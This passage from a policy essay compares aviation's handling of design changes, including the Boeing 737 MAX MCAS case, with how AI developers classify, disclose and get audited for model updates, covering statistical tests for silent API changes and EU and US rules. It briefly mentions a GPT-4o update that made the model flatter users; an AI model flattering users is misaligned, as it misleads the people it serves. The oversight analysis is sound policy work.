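where Δ measures the difference between the two sets and ε is the largest difference that can go unannounced. The simplest choice for Δ is the sum of the absolute differences. Suppose a stroke system's accuracy rises from 0.91 to 0.92, its false-alarm rate falls from 0.08 to 0.07, and the share of patients over 75 whom it recommends for transfer rises from 0.30 to 0.37. The total is 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.07 = 0.09. With ε = 0.05, the supplier would have to inform users.

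If the supplier had not measured transfers of older patients separately, the total would have been only 0.02, and the same update would have gone unannounced. The proposal therefore depends on a list of what matters, just as the definition of a minor change does. The fixed baseline prevents a series of small updates from going unannounced when they add up to a large change. But once the total exceeds ε, every later update also triggers a notice until the measurements move back. It would make sense to reset the baseline for notices each time users have been properly informed, and to keep the original one for judging safety.

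Ferrario and Hatherley would show doctors a short message in the triage software naming the recommendations that may have changed, with a comparison one click away, and give auditors the full test results. The supplier would also keep a record that the hospital had received the notice. Without that record, if a doctor unaware of the update failed to transfer a patient who then deteriorated, the supplier could show that its system was within approved limits and the hospital could show that it had trained its staff, but neither could show that the doctor had known about the change.

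When Google redirected an old model name to a new model in May 2025, it published the change in its release notes, and the API named the new model in its responses. One customer posting in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* had still spent hours looking for a mistake in their own code. An email to everyone who had recently used the old name would have been far more useful.

Developers can give advance notice only of changes they intend. xAI could not have announced an edit that bypassed its review process, and Anthropic could not have warned customers about bugs it had not found. For these faults, the comparable duty is to report them quickly after discovery. US aviation rules require a design holder to report certain serious failures and defects to the FAA within 24 hours of determining that they have occurred. A similar deadline for AI developers would need to cover unexplained declines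 as well as confirmed faults, because Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause of the bug in Claude Code.

A single threshold for notifying customers of planned updates to general-purpose models would not suit everyone. A change in tone may be trivial for a programming tool but serious for a mental-health assistant. The developer could publish the same measurements with every update and let each customer set its own threshold, ε.

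## Who classifies a change, and how outsiders can check

In aviation, the company that makes a design change usually classifies it, and AI developers do the same when they decide how closely to review an update. Aviation regulators accept this because they could not examine every small change. But delegation contributed to the failures in certifying the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed twice, killing 346 people.

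### How regulators delegate the decision

In Europe, a company that designs airliners needs a design organisation approval. EASA grants one after examining the company's design assurance system, the staff and procedures through which it controls its own work. Engineers who did not produce the evidence for a change have to check that evidence. An approved company can classify its changes as major or minor under procedures EASA has agreed to, and can approve the minor ones itself. Most major changes still go to EASA.

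The FAA grants companies an organization designation authorization (ODA). Employees in a company's ODA unit examine evidence and make findings of compliance on the FAA's behalf. Every US company that holds a type certificate for a large transport aeroplane has an ODA except Lockheed Martin, according to the FAA's proposed rule *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (Federal Register, 2024). A company with an ODA can go ahead with some projects without notifying the FAA first.

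An EASA-approved company classifies changes under its own privilege, while an ODA unit acts on behalf of the FAA. In both systems, though, the people classifying a change work for the company that wants it approved. If they call a change minor, the regulator may not see the evidence until it audits the company.

### How Boeing described MCAS

Boeing developed the 737 MAX by fitting larger engines to an existing aircraft. The engines had too little room under the wings, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. This changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high, and in one test manoeuvre the pilot's controls did not resist as smoothly as the rules required. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

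The 737 already had a speed trim system that moved the stabilizer automatically. In 2013, Boeing employees discussed whether to present MCAS as something new. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, quotes the minutes. The employees thought emphasising a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact", so they planned to call MCAS an addition to speed trim when talking to outsiders and keep the name MCAS internally. An entry in Boeing's compliance database gave another reason: "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost". An authorized representative, a Boeing employee who did certification work for the FAA, agreed to the plan.

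The committee accepts that the description was technically accurate. The whole aircraft was a major change to the 737's type certificate, so Boeing did not classify MCAS as a minor change. But a major change has many parts, and the FAA had to choose which ones to examine closely. The transport department's inspector general found that Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification that would activate only in limited conditions, so the FAA did not emphasise it.

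When a design raises an unusual question, the FAA can open an issue paper, a record of the problem and how to resolve it. It wrote 88 for the 737 MAX, none of them specifically about MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, concluded with hindsight that the FAA would probably have required one for MCAS if its engineers had fully understood the system. The panel thought the issue paper process would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise the nose.

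### Training and the redesign

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to need no more than "Level B" training to fly the 737 MAX. This meant lectures or computer lessons and a test, with no simulator, and the target was 16 hours or less. In May 2013, the chief project engineer listed an effect of MCAS on the autopilot among the risks to this goal.

The table follows the House committee's account of what Boeing knew and what it told the FAA.

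| Date | Inside Boeing | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator takes more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and finds the result "catastrophic" | Boeing does not share the result |
| December 2015 | An authorized representative asks whether the failure of a single sensor could mislead MCAS | Boeing does not pass on the concern |
| 30 March 2016, morning | Programme leaders approve a redesign that lets MCAS activate at lower speeds | Boeing mentions the wider range in some later communications, but does not update the certification plans |
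| 30 March 2016, about three hours later | Boeing's chief technical pilot asks to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | An FAA official who does not know about the redesign agrees |
| June 2016 | Engineers discuss a pilot's difficulty with repeated activations, and one doubts that it is a safety issue | Boeing does not pass on the concern |

The redesign also raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabilizer, from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5. An earlier version of MCAS, on a Boeing military tanker, used at least two sensors to measure the angle of the oncoming air. It moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and pilots could stop it by pulling back on the controls. On the 737 MAX, MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly.

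Boeing's safety assessment considered a single activation of MCAS, not a series. Investigators concluded that Boeing should have graded an MCAS failure as catastrophic, which would have required a much more rigorous analysis. Boeing employees had noted in 2014 that the failure would be minor if pilots had a warning light and major if they didn't. Boeing considered a dedicated light but left it out.

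The FAA at first kept the authority to approve two safety analyses that covered MCAS. In December 2016 it delegated approval of one to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected a version of the other because some information needed correcting, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing. By then it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to the company. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

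In October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed the following March after another false reading. The Lion Air investigators noted that a crew who did not know about MCAS might have mistaken it for speed trim, although MCAS moved the stabilizer faster.

### A failure within the rules

Boeing denies hiding MCAS. It told the committee in a letter that employees had repeatedly identified the system to regulators by name and described it as new. Boeing also pointed out that FAA staff had observed the expanded version during flight tests. The international panel agreed that the FAA knew something about MCAS, but found that the information was fragmented and had gone to groups that were not in contact with each other.

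The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that it had still led to "a significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. An unfinished FAA review after the first crash also found gaps in what Boeing had provided, but no breach of the rules. No rule specifically required Boeing to report the slow reaction in the simulator or the representative's question about the sensor.

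Commercial pressure made such omissions more likely. The international panel found signs that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on employees who held FAA authority, as reported in Insurance Journal's *Global Safety Regulators Fault U.S., ‘Undue Pressure’ from Boeing* (2019). The inspector general concluded in 2021 that the structure of Boeing's ODA did not ensure its members were independent enough. An authorized representative did ask the right question about the sensor in 2015, but no one had a duty to take such questions to someone outside the company.

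### The 2020 Act and the FAA's policy

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. Under section 105, the FAA must require companies to submit safety critical information about large transport aeroplanes, even where it has delegated the certification work. The Act defines five kinds:

- details of any system that can operate essential controls, or change the flight path or airspeed, without a command from the crew
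- details of the autopilot and automatic throttle
- failures or operating conditions that the company expects to have a hazardous or catastrophic outcome
- poor handling that would break the rules if software did not correct it
- safety assessments of the uncommanded and automatic systems above, and of any other system whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

MCAS moved the stabilizer without a command, and Boeing had added it to correct the aircraft's handling, so it would have been on the list however Boeing described it. The main strength of section 105 is that whether a function moves a control surface by itself is a question of fact, while people can argue at length about whether a function is new or an extension of an old one.

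The Act also covers later discoveries and design changes that would "materially alter" what a company has already submitted. The FAA's *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information*, a notice signed in March 2026, interprets this phrase broadly to include anything that could affect a showing of compliance, an assumption behind the certification (including those about pilots' behaviour and training), or the FAA's decision on how much to delegate. The redesign of March 2016 would almost certainly have met this definition.

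In November 2023 the FAA also adopted its policy that no change can be minor if it materially alters this information, according to Reuters' *US FAA tightens aircraft certification oversight after Boeing MAX crashes*. The draft gave companies with delegated authority six months to revise their procedures so that they would not approve such changes as minor themselves. This policy alone would have made little difference to the 737 MAX, which was already a major change, and the duty to disclose would have mattered more. The policy is more useful for later changes to an aircraft already in service.

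The fix is still incomplete. In January 2024 the FAA proposed a permanent disclosure rule that would require applicants to submit the information within a year of applying or six months before their requested certification date, whichever came first. In a March 2026 notice, the FAA extended the interim arrangements because it was still working on the rule. The company also has to recognise that a change alters its earlier submission. If its engineers do not see that a redesign undermines an assumption about how quickly pilots react, they will not report the change.

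### The case for letting developers classify

AI developers have even more freedom than Boeing had, because no regulator reviews how they classify most updates. Like Boeing, they also work under commercial pressure. Boeing was responding to a more efficient aircraft from Airbus, and OpenAI was testing versions of GPT-4o partly on how often users came back. Boeing employees in 2013 aimed to avoid scrutiny. Nothing in the public record suggests that OpenAI had the same aim when it described its April 2025 update as subtle, but an honest underestimate can also lead to too little review.

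There are still strong reasons to let developers classify most updates. When the FAA proposed in 1969 that manufacturers report defects, it reasoned that they had the expertise to judge how serious a failure was. AI developers have the same advantage. They hold the weights, the training data, the records of earlier tests and the complaints from users, nearly all of which an outside reviewer would have to request. Developers can also act quickly. If OpenAI had waited for an outside classification before patching GPT-4o's system prompt, users would have had the unedited version for longer.

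Moving the decision to a regulator would not necessarily improve it. The international panel found that the FAA lacked the resources and expertise to examine the 737 MAX's design changes fully. FAA managers also sided with Boeing against some of the agency's own specialists over lightning protection on the 787. A new AI regulator would probably have fewer experts than the FAA and many more changes to consider.

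Self-classification therefore seems unavoidable for routine updates, but MCAS suggests that a developer should define major changes by facts that are hard to redescribe. "A new reward signal", "a new tool" and "a looser safety filter" are better entries on its list than "a substantial change in behaviour", because a product team can easily convince itself that a change is not substantial. The April 2025 update added a reward signal based on users' ratings, so such a list would have classed it as major even if everyone at OpenAI had thought it subtle.

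The developer should also reconsider the class whenever the update itself changes. Boeing told the FAA about a function with limited power, then made it about four times as powerful. Similarly, a reviewer may approve a fine-tune as a small correction, and the training team may then add more data or combine the fine-tune with other changes. Recording exactly what the reviewer examined makes it possible to notice such changes.

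Whoever classifies an update should not report to the people responsible for launching it, and should have somewhere to take unresolved doubts. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought GPT-4o's behaviour was slightly off, but the company overrode them. If a rule sent such disagreements to a board member or a regulator, nobody would have to decide in advance which doubts were justified. The rule would produce some false alarms, but many fewer than reviewing every update externally would.

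In serious cases, a regulator could also withdraw a developer's right to classify its own updates. When Boeing redesigned MCAS after the crashes, the FAA made the findings of compliance itself instead of delegating them, HSToday reports. A developer that misclassified a harmful update could similarly lose the right for a time.

### Detecting a change from outside

All these arrangements depend on someone knowing that an update has happened. Outsiders cannot inspect the weights of a closed model, but they can send the same prompts at different times and compare the answers. A single changed answer is weak evidence of an update, because the serving software picks words partly at random. Outsiders therefore have to test whether two collections of answers come from the same probability distribution, which statisticians call a two-sample problem.

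In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao and colleagues addressed this problem with a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It needs a kernel, a function k that scores how similar two answers are. If x and x′ are answers from the reference version and y and y′ are answers from the API, then

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where E is the average over random pairs. The first two terms measure how similar the answers within each collection are, and the third measures how similar they are across the two collections. If the distributions are the same, the terms cancel out.

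Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B. The old version gives A 70 per cent of the time, and the new one gives it 50 per cent of the time. Let k be 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. Two answers from the old version match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and two from the new version match with probability 0.50. An old and a new answer also match with probability 0.50. The result is

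MMD² = 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08.

With a limited number of answers, even two identical versions will produce an estimate slightly different from zero. The test therefore compares the estimate with what chance alone would produce:

1. Collect answers to the same prompts from the reference and the API, and estimate the MMD.
2. Mix the two collections, divide them again at random, and recalculate.
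3. Repeat the shuffling many times.
4. Conclude that the distributions differ if very few of the shuffled results are as large as the original one.

For example, if 20 of 999 shuffles reach the original value, the p-value is (20 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.021, which is below the usual 5 per cent threshold.

Long answers are almost never identical, so a kernel that checks for exact matches provides little information when the sample is small. Gao and colleagues instead used a kernel that counts how many characters or tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) match position by position. If answers from the API differ from the reference answers in more positions than the reference answers differ from one another, the model has probably changed.

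This test had a median detection rate of 77.4 per cent across alterations including compression, fine-tuning and watermarking, using an average of only 10 answers per prompt. The researchers then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's open-weight Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven produced answers from a different distribution than the weights Meta had released, probably without many of their customers knowing.

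The 77.4 per cent figure is a median, and the test missed some kinds of alteration much more often than others. Testing an unchanged API every day at the 5 per cent threshold would also produce about 18 false alarms a year. An auditor would therefore need a stricter threshold or a second test to confirm each alarm.

### Later tests

The Llama services were easy to check because anyone can download the original weights and generate reference answers. For a closed model, an outsider has to save answers before the change, and can show only that the API has changed since then.

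*DiFR* (2025) describes a successor by Zhu and colleagues, the rank-based uniformity test. For each prompt, the auditor requests one answer from the API and typically generates 100 from a trusted local copy of the model. The auditor then ranks the API's answer against the local ones by the probabilities the local model assigns. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so the ranks over many prompts should be evenly spread. If they cluster at one end, the API is probably running something else. The provider is less likely to recognise the audit because it receives each prompt only once. But the method needs a local copy of the model, so outsiders cannot use it on closed models.

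Both tests compare distributions. *DiFR* contrasts this with a check that uses a shared sampling seed, the number that fixes the software's random choices. If the auditor knows the seed, a trusted copy of the model should produce the same words as the API, apart from small differences caused by the hardware. The auditor can then check individual answers instead of collecting many. This requires the provider's cooperation, so it is more useful for confirming a provider's claim that nothing has changed than for catching a hidden change.

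*AgentProv* (2026) applies the MMD to models that act as agents. It gives the model a set of standard situations and records which tool the model chooses in each, such as a web search or a calculator. Its kernel treats two observations as similar only if the situation and the tool choice are both the same, as in the example with answers A and B. Rewording an answer does not affect the result unless the tool choice also changes. For a company whose agent can make purchases, a change in these choices may matter much more than a change in style.

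A test that finds no difference does not prove that the model is unchanged, because the sample may have been too small. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) applies the logic of a non-inferiority test to the MMD and declares two distributions equivalent only if the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen margin. The method was not designed specifically for language models, but an auditor could use it to support a finding that an API had stayed within a limit.

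### Why a detected change may not matter

Choosing that limit would be difficult because the MMD does not measure harm. In the example above, MMD² is 0.08 whether answers A and B are two ways of greeting the user or A is "keep taking your medicine" and B is "stop taking it". EASA can set a numerical limit for aircraft noise because researchers have studied how different noise levels affect people on the ground. Nobody has studied how different MMD values affect users, and a single limit could not suit every prompt.

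A statistically significant result doesn't show that a change has an appreciable effect, because the tests can also detect differences too small to matter. *AgentProv* notes that any difference in the distribution of tool choices is detectable with enough samples. For example, if a model's preference between two equally good search tools moves from 50 to 51 per cent, a test using about 39,000 choices from each version would detect the shift four times out of five.

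A serious change can also escape detection. When Anthropic's routing error affected 0.8 per cent of requests, a test that collected 250 answers would have included about two misrouted ones, probably too few to notice. Outsiders can miss a change if they test the wrong product. OpenAI released its April 2025 update in ChatGPT but not through the API, so API tests could not have detected it.

If OpenAI had put the update on the API, a sensitive test would probably have detected both it and the company's harmless GPT-4o updates. To tell them apart, someone would have had to read the answers or use a tool that describes how the answers differ. An outsider's test is more useful for checking a developer's public record of updates. If the model's answers change on a day with no entry, customers or a regulator can ask what happened and how the developer classified it. The cause could be an undeclared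 update, an unauthorised edit or a fault that the developer has not noticed.

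## When updates add up to a new model, and what AI rules now require

Classifying an aircraft change as major determines how a regulator reviews it. Aviation uses two further classes to decide which requirements the changed aircraft must meet and whether it is still the design that the regulator approved. The FAA considers earlier changes when it applies those two classes. AI regulators face similar decisions, because a developer can keep one model name through many updates until little of the original model is left.

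### Significant and substantial changes

By default, Section 21.101 of the US regulations, known as the changed product rule, requires a change and the areas it affects to meet the latest requirements, not the ones in effect when the FAA first approved the design. Otherwise a design holder could keep amending an old certificate and never catch up with newer rules. The FAA approved the 737 MAX, for example, under a type certificate it had first issued in 1967.

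The FAA's *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016) explains the exceptions. A design holder may use earlier requirements, if they are adequate, in any of these situations:

- The change is not significant.
- The change does not affect the part of the aircraft in question.
- Meeting the newer requirement would not contribute materially to safety.
- Meeting the newer requirement would be impractical.

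A change is automatically significant if the aircraft loses its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions used for certification no longer hold. Replacing piston engines with turboprops changes the general configuration. Making the whole fuselage from composite instead of metal changes the principles of construction. Pressurising an unpressurised fuselage invalidates the certification assumptions.

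Section 21.19 covers substantial changes, which are so extensive that the FAA needs "a substantially complete investigation of compliance". Going from four engines to two is an example. The design holder then has to apply for a new type certificate.

| Class | Test | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | No appreciable effect on the listed characteristics | Light approval, and automatically not significant |
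| Major but not significant | Appreciable effect, but the configuration, construction and assumptions still hold | Earlier requirements may still apply |
| Significant | The configuration, construction or assumptions do not hold | Latest requirements, with exceptions |
| Substantial | Nearly everything needs a new showing of compliance | New type certificate |

The assumptions are the most useful of these criteria for AI models. In the FAA's guidance, they include an aircraft's role, its pilots' training and the methods of showing compliance. A chatbot's developer also makes assumptions about what people use the model for and which tests can reveal a problem. Giving a chatbot the power to spend money would invalidate some of those assumptions, so it could be a significant change. Releasing a newly pre-trained model under an old name would be closer to a substantial change.

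The consequence of a significant change also translates well to AI models. If a developer has introduced better safety tests since releasing a model, a significant update would be the time to apply them to the whole model, including behaviour the update was not meant to change.

### Counting earlier changes

A design holder could try to avoid the changed product rule by dividing a large change into small ones. The FAA's definition of a significant change guards against this, because the agency judges each change "in the context of all previous relevant design changes". If a design holder raised an aircraft's maximum weight by 8 per cent three times, the new maximum would be 1.08³ ≈ 1.26 times the original. When judging the third increase, the FAA would consider the whole 26 per cent rather than only the last 8 per cent.

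Minor changes still leave a gap. They are automatically classed as not significant, so a long series of them triggers no review under section 21.101 until the design holder proposes a major change.

Section 21.19 is weaker on this point because it refers to how extensive "the proposed change" is. A design holder could turn one aircraft into a very different one through a series of proposals, none of them extensive. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress told the FAA in a 2020 Act to review both rules, and in April 2024 the agency set up a committee to advise it.

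The committee made 14 recommendations in December 2024. One was to rewrite section 21.19 so that the FAA would compare the resulting aircraft with a fixed earlier design, called the "reference type design", instead of deciding by the size of the latest change.

The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Addendum to Final Report* (July 2026) added 28 recommendations, many of them definitions. A change would be substantial only if it was already significant and "none or only a minimal amount" of the existing compliance data could be reused. Assessing significance would include "accounting for all previous relevant design changes to the baseline product", a firmer phrase than the current "in the context of". The committee also wanted the decision on whether a change is significant to depend on the aircraft alone, not on later revisions of the regulations.

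Regulators from several countries had criticised the 2024 report's definition of a "product level change" as complex and imprecise, and thought it was likely to result in a different and perhaps lower number of significant changes. The committee simplified the definition. It also objected to the phrase "assumptions used for certification", which it believed people saw as a "wild card" for classing changes as significant. The phrase could cause the same problem in AI, where developers have written down far fewer of their assumptions.

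The committee can only recommend. Section 21.19 still had its old wording when the addendum appeared.

### Ten updates that each pass

The same problem is easy to reproduce with a model. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in 1 per cent of relevant conversations, and its developer accepts any update that raises this rate by at most 0.5 percentage points. The developer then releases ten updates, each raising the rate by 0.2 points.

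| Version | Failure rate | Rise since the previous version | Rise since the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0% | | |
| Update 1 | 1.2% | 0.2 points, passes | 0.2 points, passes |
| Update 2 | 1.4% | 0.2 points, passes | 0.4 points, passes |
| Update 3 | 1.6% | 0.2 points, passes | 0.6 points, fails |
| Update 10 | 3.0% | 0.2 points, passes | 2.0 points, fails |

If the developer compares each update with the version before it, all ten pass, even though together they triple the failure rate. Better tests would not change this, because each update is within the margin. If the developer compares each update with the original instead, the third one fails.

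Comparing with the original also makes the drift much easier to measure. With a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and an 80 per cent chance of detection, the standard formula for the first step, from 1.0 to 1.2 per cent, gives

n = 6.18 × (0.0099 + 0.0119) / 0.002² ≈ 34,000

prompts for each version. For the whole rise from 1 to 3 per cent it gives

n = 6.18 × (0.0099 + 0.0291) / 0.02² ≈ 600.

A developer that could never afford to detect the individual steps could therefore detect their sum quite cheaply.

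This works only if the original stays available. Stored scores are enough for tests the developer ran at the time, but running a test invented later requires the old weights and settings. The original must also have been acceptable, and OpenAI restored a version of GPT-4o in April 2025 that was not.

Improvements can also leave room for later updates to make the model worse. If one update lowers the failure rate from 1.0 to 0.4 per cent, later updates could raise it by 1.1 percentage points without exceeding the original limit of 1.5 per cent. The developer could prevent this by comparing each update with the best version so far, but would then sometimes have to reject an update that was slightly worse in one respect and much better in others. Aviation's noise rules offer a compromise by restricting which reductions a company may count.

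The developer will eventually want a new baseline, because a three-year-old model is a poor standard for judging one with new tools and uses. The sensible time to reset it is after a full evaluation against current requirements. If every approved update automatically became the next baseline, the developer would again be comparing each update only with the one before it.

### Triggers based on computing power

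The European Union's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models. The company that develops such a model and puts it on the market is its "provider". The Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk", the category with the heaviest duties, if its training used more than 10²⁵ individual calculations, known as floating-point operations (FLOP).

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) address when a changed model becomes a new one. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run. Anything the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release, belongs to "the same model's lifecycle rather than giving rise to new models". The Commission chose this broad view because developers compress models, merge their weights and train them on one another's outputs, which makes it hard to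 say where one model ends.

By contrast, an earlier draft allowed for the possibility that a provider's own modifications, including fine-tuning, could create a new model, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

The final version still regulates later training by requiring a provider to keep its documentation up to date throughout the model's life and, if the model has systemic risk, to assess and reduce that risk continuously. The Commission expects more thorough work at regular intervals and "before key decisions". But no amount of fine-tuning turns the model into a new one, so this rule has no equivalent of the point at which an aircraft needs a new certificate.

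Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold for such a change is a modification that uses one third of the computing power used in the original training. The new provider's documentation duties cover only the modification.

Companies often don't know how much computing power the original training used. If they can't estimate it either, the Commission sets the threshold at one third of a standard figure (10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk). This can change the result. Suppose the original training used 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the modification uses 1 × 10²⁵. A company that knows the first figure stays below its threshold of 2 × 10²⁵, but one that can't determine or estimate it exceeds its threshold of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ with the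 same modification.

The Commission set the threshold because it expected so much additional training to change a model significantly. But less training can also do so, as Williams and co-authors pointed out about compute thresholds in general. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the publication's lawyers have seen fine-tuning with modest data, and far less than a third of the original computing power, quickly and materially change what a model could do. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications currently met the criterion and called it "primarily forward-looking".

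The threshold also refers to "the modification" in the singular. A company that made four separate modifications, each using a tenth of the original computing power, could argue that none reached the threshold, although together they used 40 per cent.

Computing power is a useful measure because a company can calculate it in advance. Much like an aircraft's weight, it is easy to measure but only loosely connected to safety. Aviation's criteria include weight but do not rely on it alone.

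### Triggers based on the case for safety

The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to aviation's approach. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts, and the Commission accepts it as an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. The safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, requires signatories to send the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why they consider a model's systemic risks acceptable.

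Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update this report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the justification "has been materially undermined". One example is that "the model's capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances have changed or will change materially". Propensities are tendencies in how a model behaves, and affordances include what its surroundings let it do, such as use certain tools. Under the Code, these changes can come from further training, new tools or more computing power per answer. Other examples of grounds for an update are a material change in how people use the model, a serious incident or near miss, and a discovery that the earlier tests were not valid.

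When the cause is a deliberate change that the signatory intends to release, the new report and a full risk assessment "need to be completed before the change is made available on the market". The signatory does not have to repeat parts of the old assessment that still apply. The process for a major change in aviation is very similar, because the applicant reuses evidence that the change has not affected.

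The Code also helps signatories decide when a full assessment is necessary. They must run lighter evaluations, which may be automated, at trigger points they choose in advance, based for example on time, training compute, stage of development or access to tools. If the results are worrying, the signatory investigates more thoroughly. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months unless an exception applies, which limits how long drift can go unexamined.

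A model that is no more dangerous than one already assessed gets lighter treatment. The Code calls it a "similarly safe or safer model", and it must meet three conditions for each systemic risk concerned:

- The signatory foresees no materially different way in which the risk could arise.
- Its scores on simple benchmarks are "all lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" those of the reference model, apart from minor increases in capability that do not materially raise the risk.
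- The signatory knows of no difference, for example in capabilities, propensities or safeguards, that could foreseeably raise the risk materially.

Lower scores count as safer because the benchmarks measure dangerous abilities. A model that qualifies does not need independent outside evaluators for that risk, and one that qualifies for every identified risk is exempt from the six-monthly reports.

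This is AI regulation's closest equivalent to "no appreciable effect", and it includes a sensible protection against drift. A reference model must normally have been through the full assessment, so a developer can't build a chain of models, each declared similar to the one before, in which only the first was fully assessed. Aviation applies the same principle to helicopters, whose noise baseline the company must have measured in flight.

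Models that were on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 are an exception. They can serve as references without a full assessment if the developer has enough information about them and no other reason to think their risks are unacceptable. A developer could therefore compare its newer models with an older one whose risks nobody had assessed by the Code's standard.

The number of companies these rules should cover is also unsettled. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the people who led the drafting wrote that they had assumed only 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the rules. They warned that hundreds of models might exceed 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years and urged the Commission to revise the threshold.

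### Triggers that the developer defines

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Instead, a large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a model has changed enough to need a new report. The law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and later fine-tuning counts toward that total.

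Although the developer writes the definition, the state can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, so a precise definition becomes binding once the company publishes it. This gives the company a good reason to write a vague one. A developer that promised a report after every new reward signal would take on a duty that a competitor could avoid by promising one after "meaningful" changes.

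New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 with amendments that brought it closer to California's law. A proposal for government use of AI relies on the phrase "material model change", which would leave the same room for argument unless the contract or rule defined "material".

Developers' own frameworks for dangerous capabilities are more specific, but they look mainly for models becoming more capable:

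- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its version of April 2025, covers updates that could plausibly reach a new threshold of dangerous capability. Its examples include incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains, and changes in deployment that make the earlier safety reports inapplicable.
- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in the version in effect that spring, required a new comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). It also required one once six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated.
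- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its version of September 2025, provides for a further assessment if a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

The word "unexpectedly" in OpenAI's example raises a familiar problem, because the company has to test an update to find out that it needs testing. Anthropic's six-month rule avoided this problem. It was also the only one of these company triggers that counted small changes together, because it applied even if no single update had mattered. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and now relies more on risk reports that it publishes every few months. These can serve the same purpose if each report considers everything that has changed since the original assessment.

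None of these capability triggers is designed for an update that makes a model behave worse without making it more capable. A model that starts flattering its users may score the same as before on biology and hacking tests. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it removed persuasion from the risks the framework tracks, reasoning that other policies would address it.

### Changes approved in advance

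A regulator can also approve a range of changes in advance. EASA's exception for software parameters works this way, and two sets of rules extend the idea to AI.

The EU AI Act uses the term "substantial modification" for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use in recruitment or that authorities use in border management. It means a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A system that has been substantially modified needs a new assessment. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count. Despite the similar name, a substantial modification has a lower bar than aviation's "substantial change", because a single unplanned update that broke one requirement would be enough.

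These rules are not yet in force. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that amendments adopted in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in regulated products. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) noted in June that the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

For systems already in service on those dates, the duties will generally begin only if their design changes significantly. As with the changed product rule, an old design can stay under old rules until a large enough change brings it under new ones. Under either approach, a company might leave a flawed system alone, or divide an improvement into small steps, to avoid a costly assessment. Aviation rules at least require the regulator to add the steps together.

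The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone further with medical devices. Since a change in the law in 2022, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with its device. The plan has three parts:

1. a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make
2. a protocol for making and testing them, including the data, the retraining method and the results that the new version must achieve
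3. an assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the changes might interact.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application. For example, a company whose software detects collapsed lungs on X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, and promise to release the retrained version only if it still finds at least 90 per cent of cases in the original test set. The plan would not cover a new network that also detected tumours.

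There is little experience of retraining to learn from. In *Regulating AI Adaptation*, Kevin Wu and colleagues (2024) examined public records of FDA-authorised AI devices and found reports of updates by retraining on new data for fewer than 2 per cent of them. For nearly a quarter, the records included new functions or marketing claims. The records may miss some retraining that manufacturers did not have to report, but they show nothing close to the pace at which developers update chatbots.

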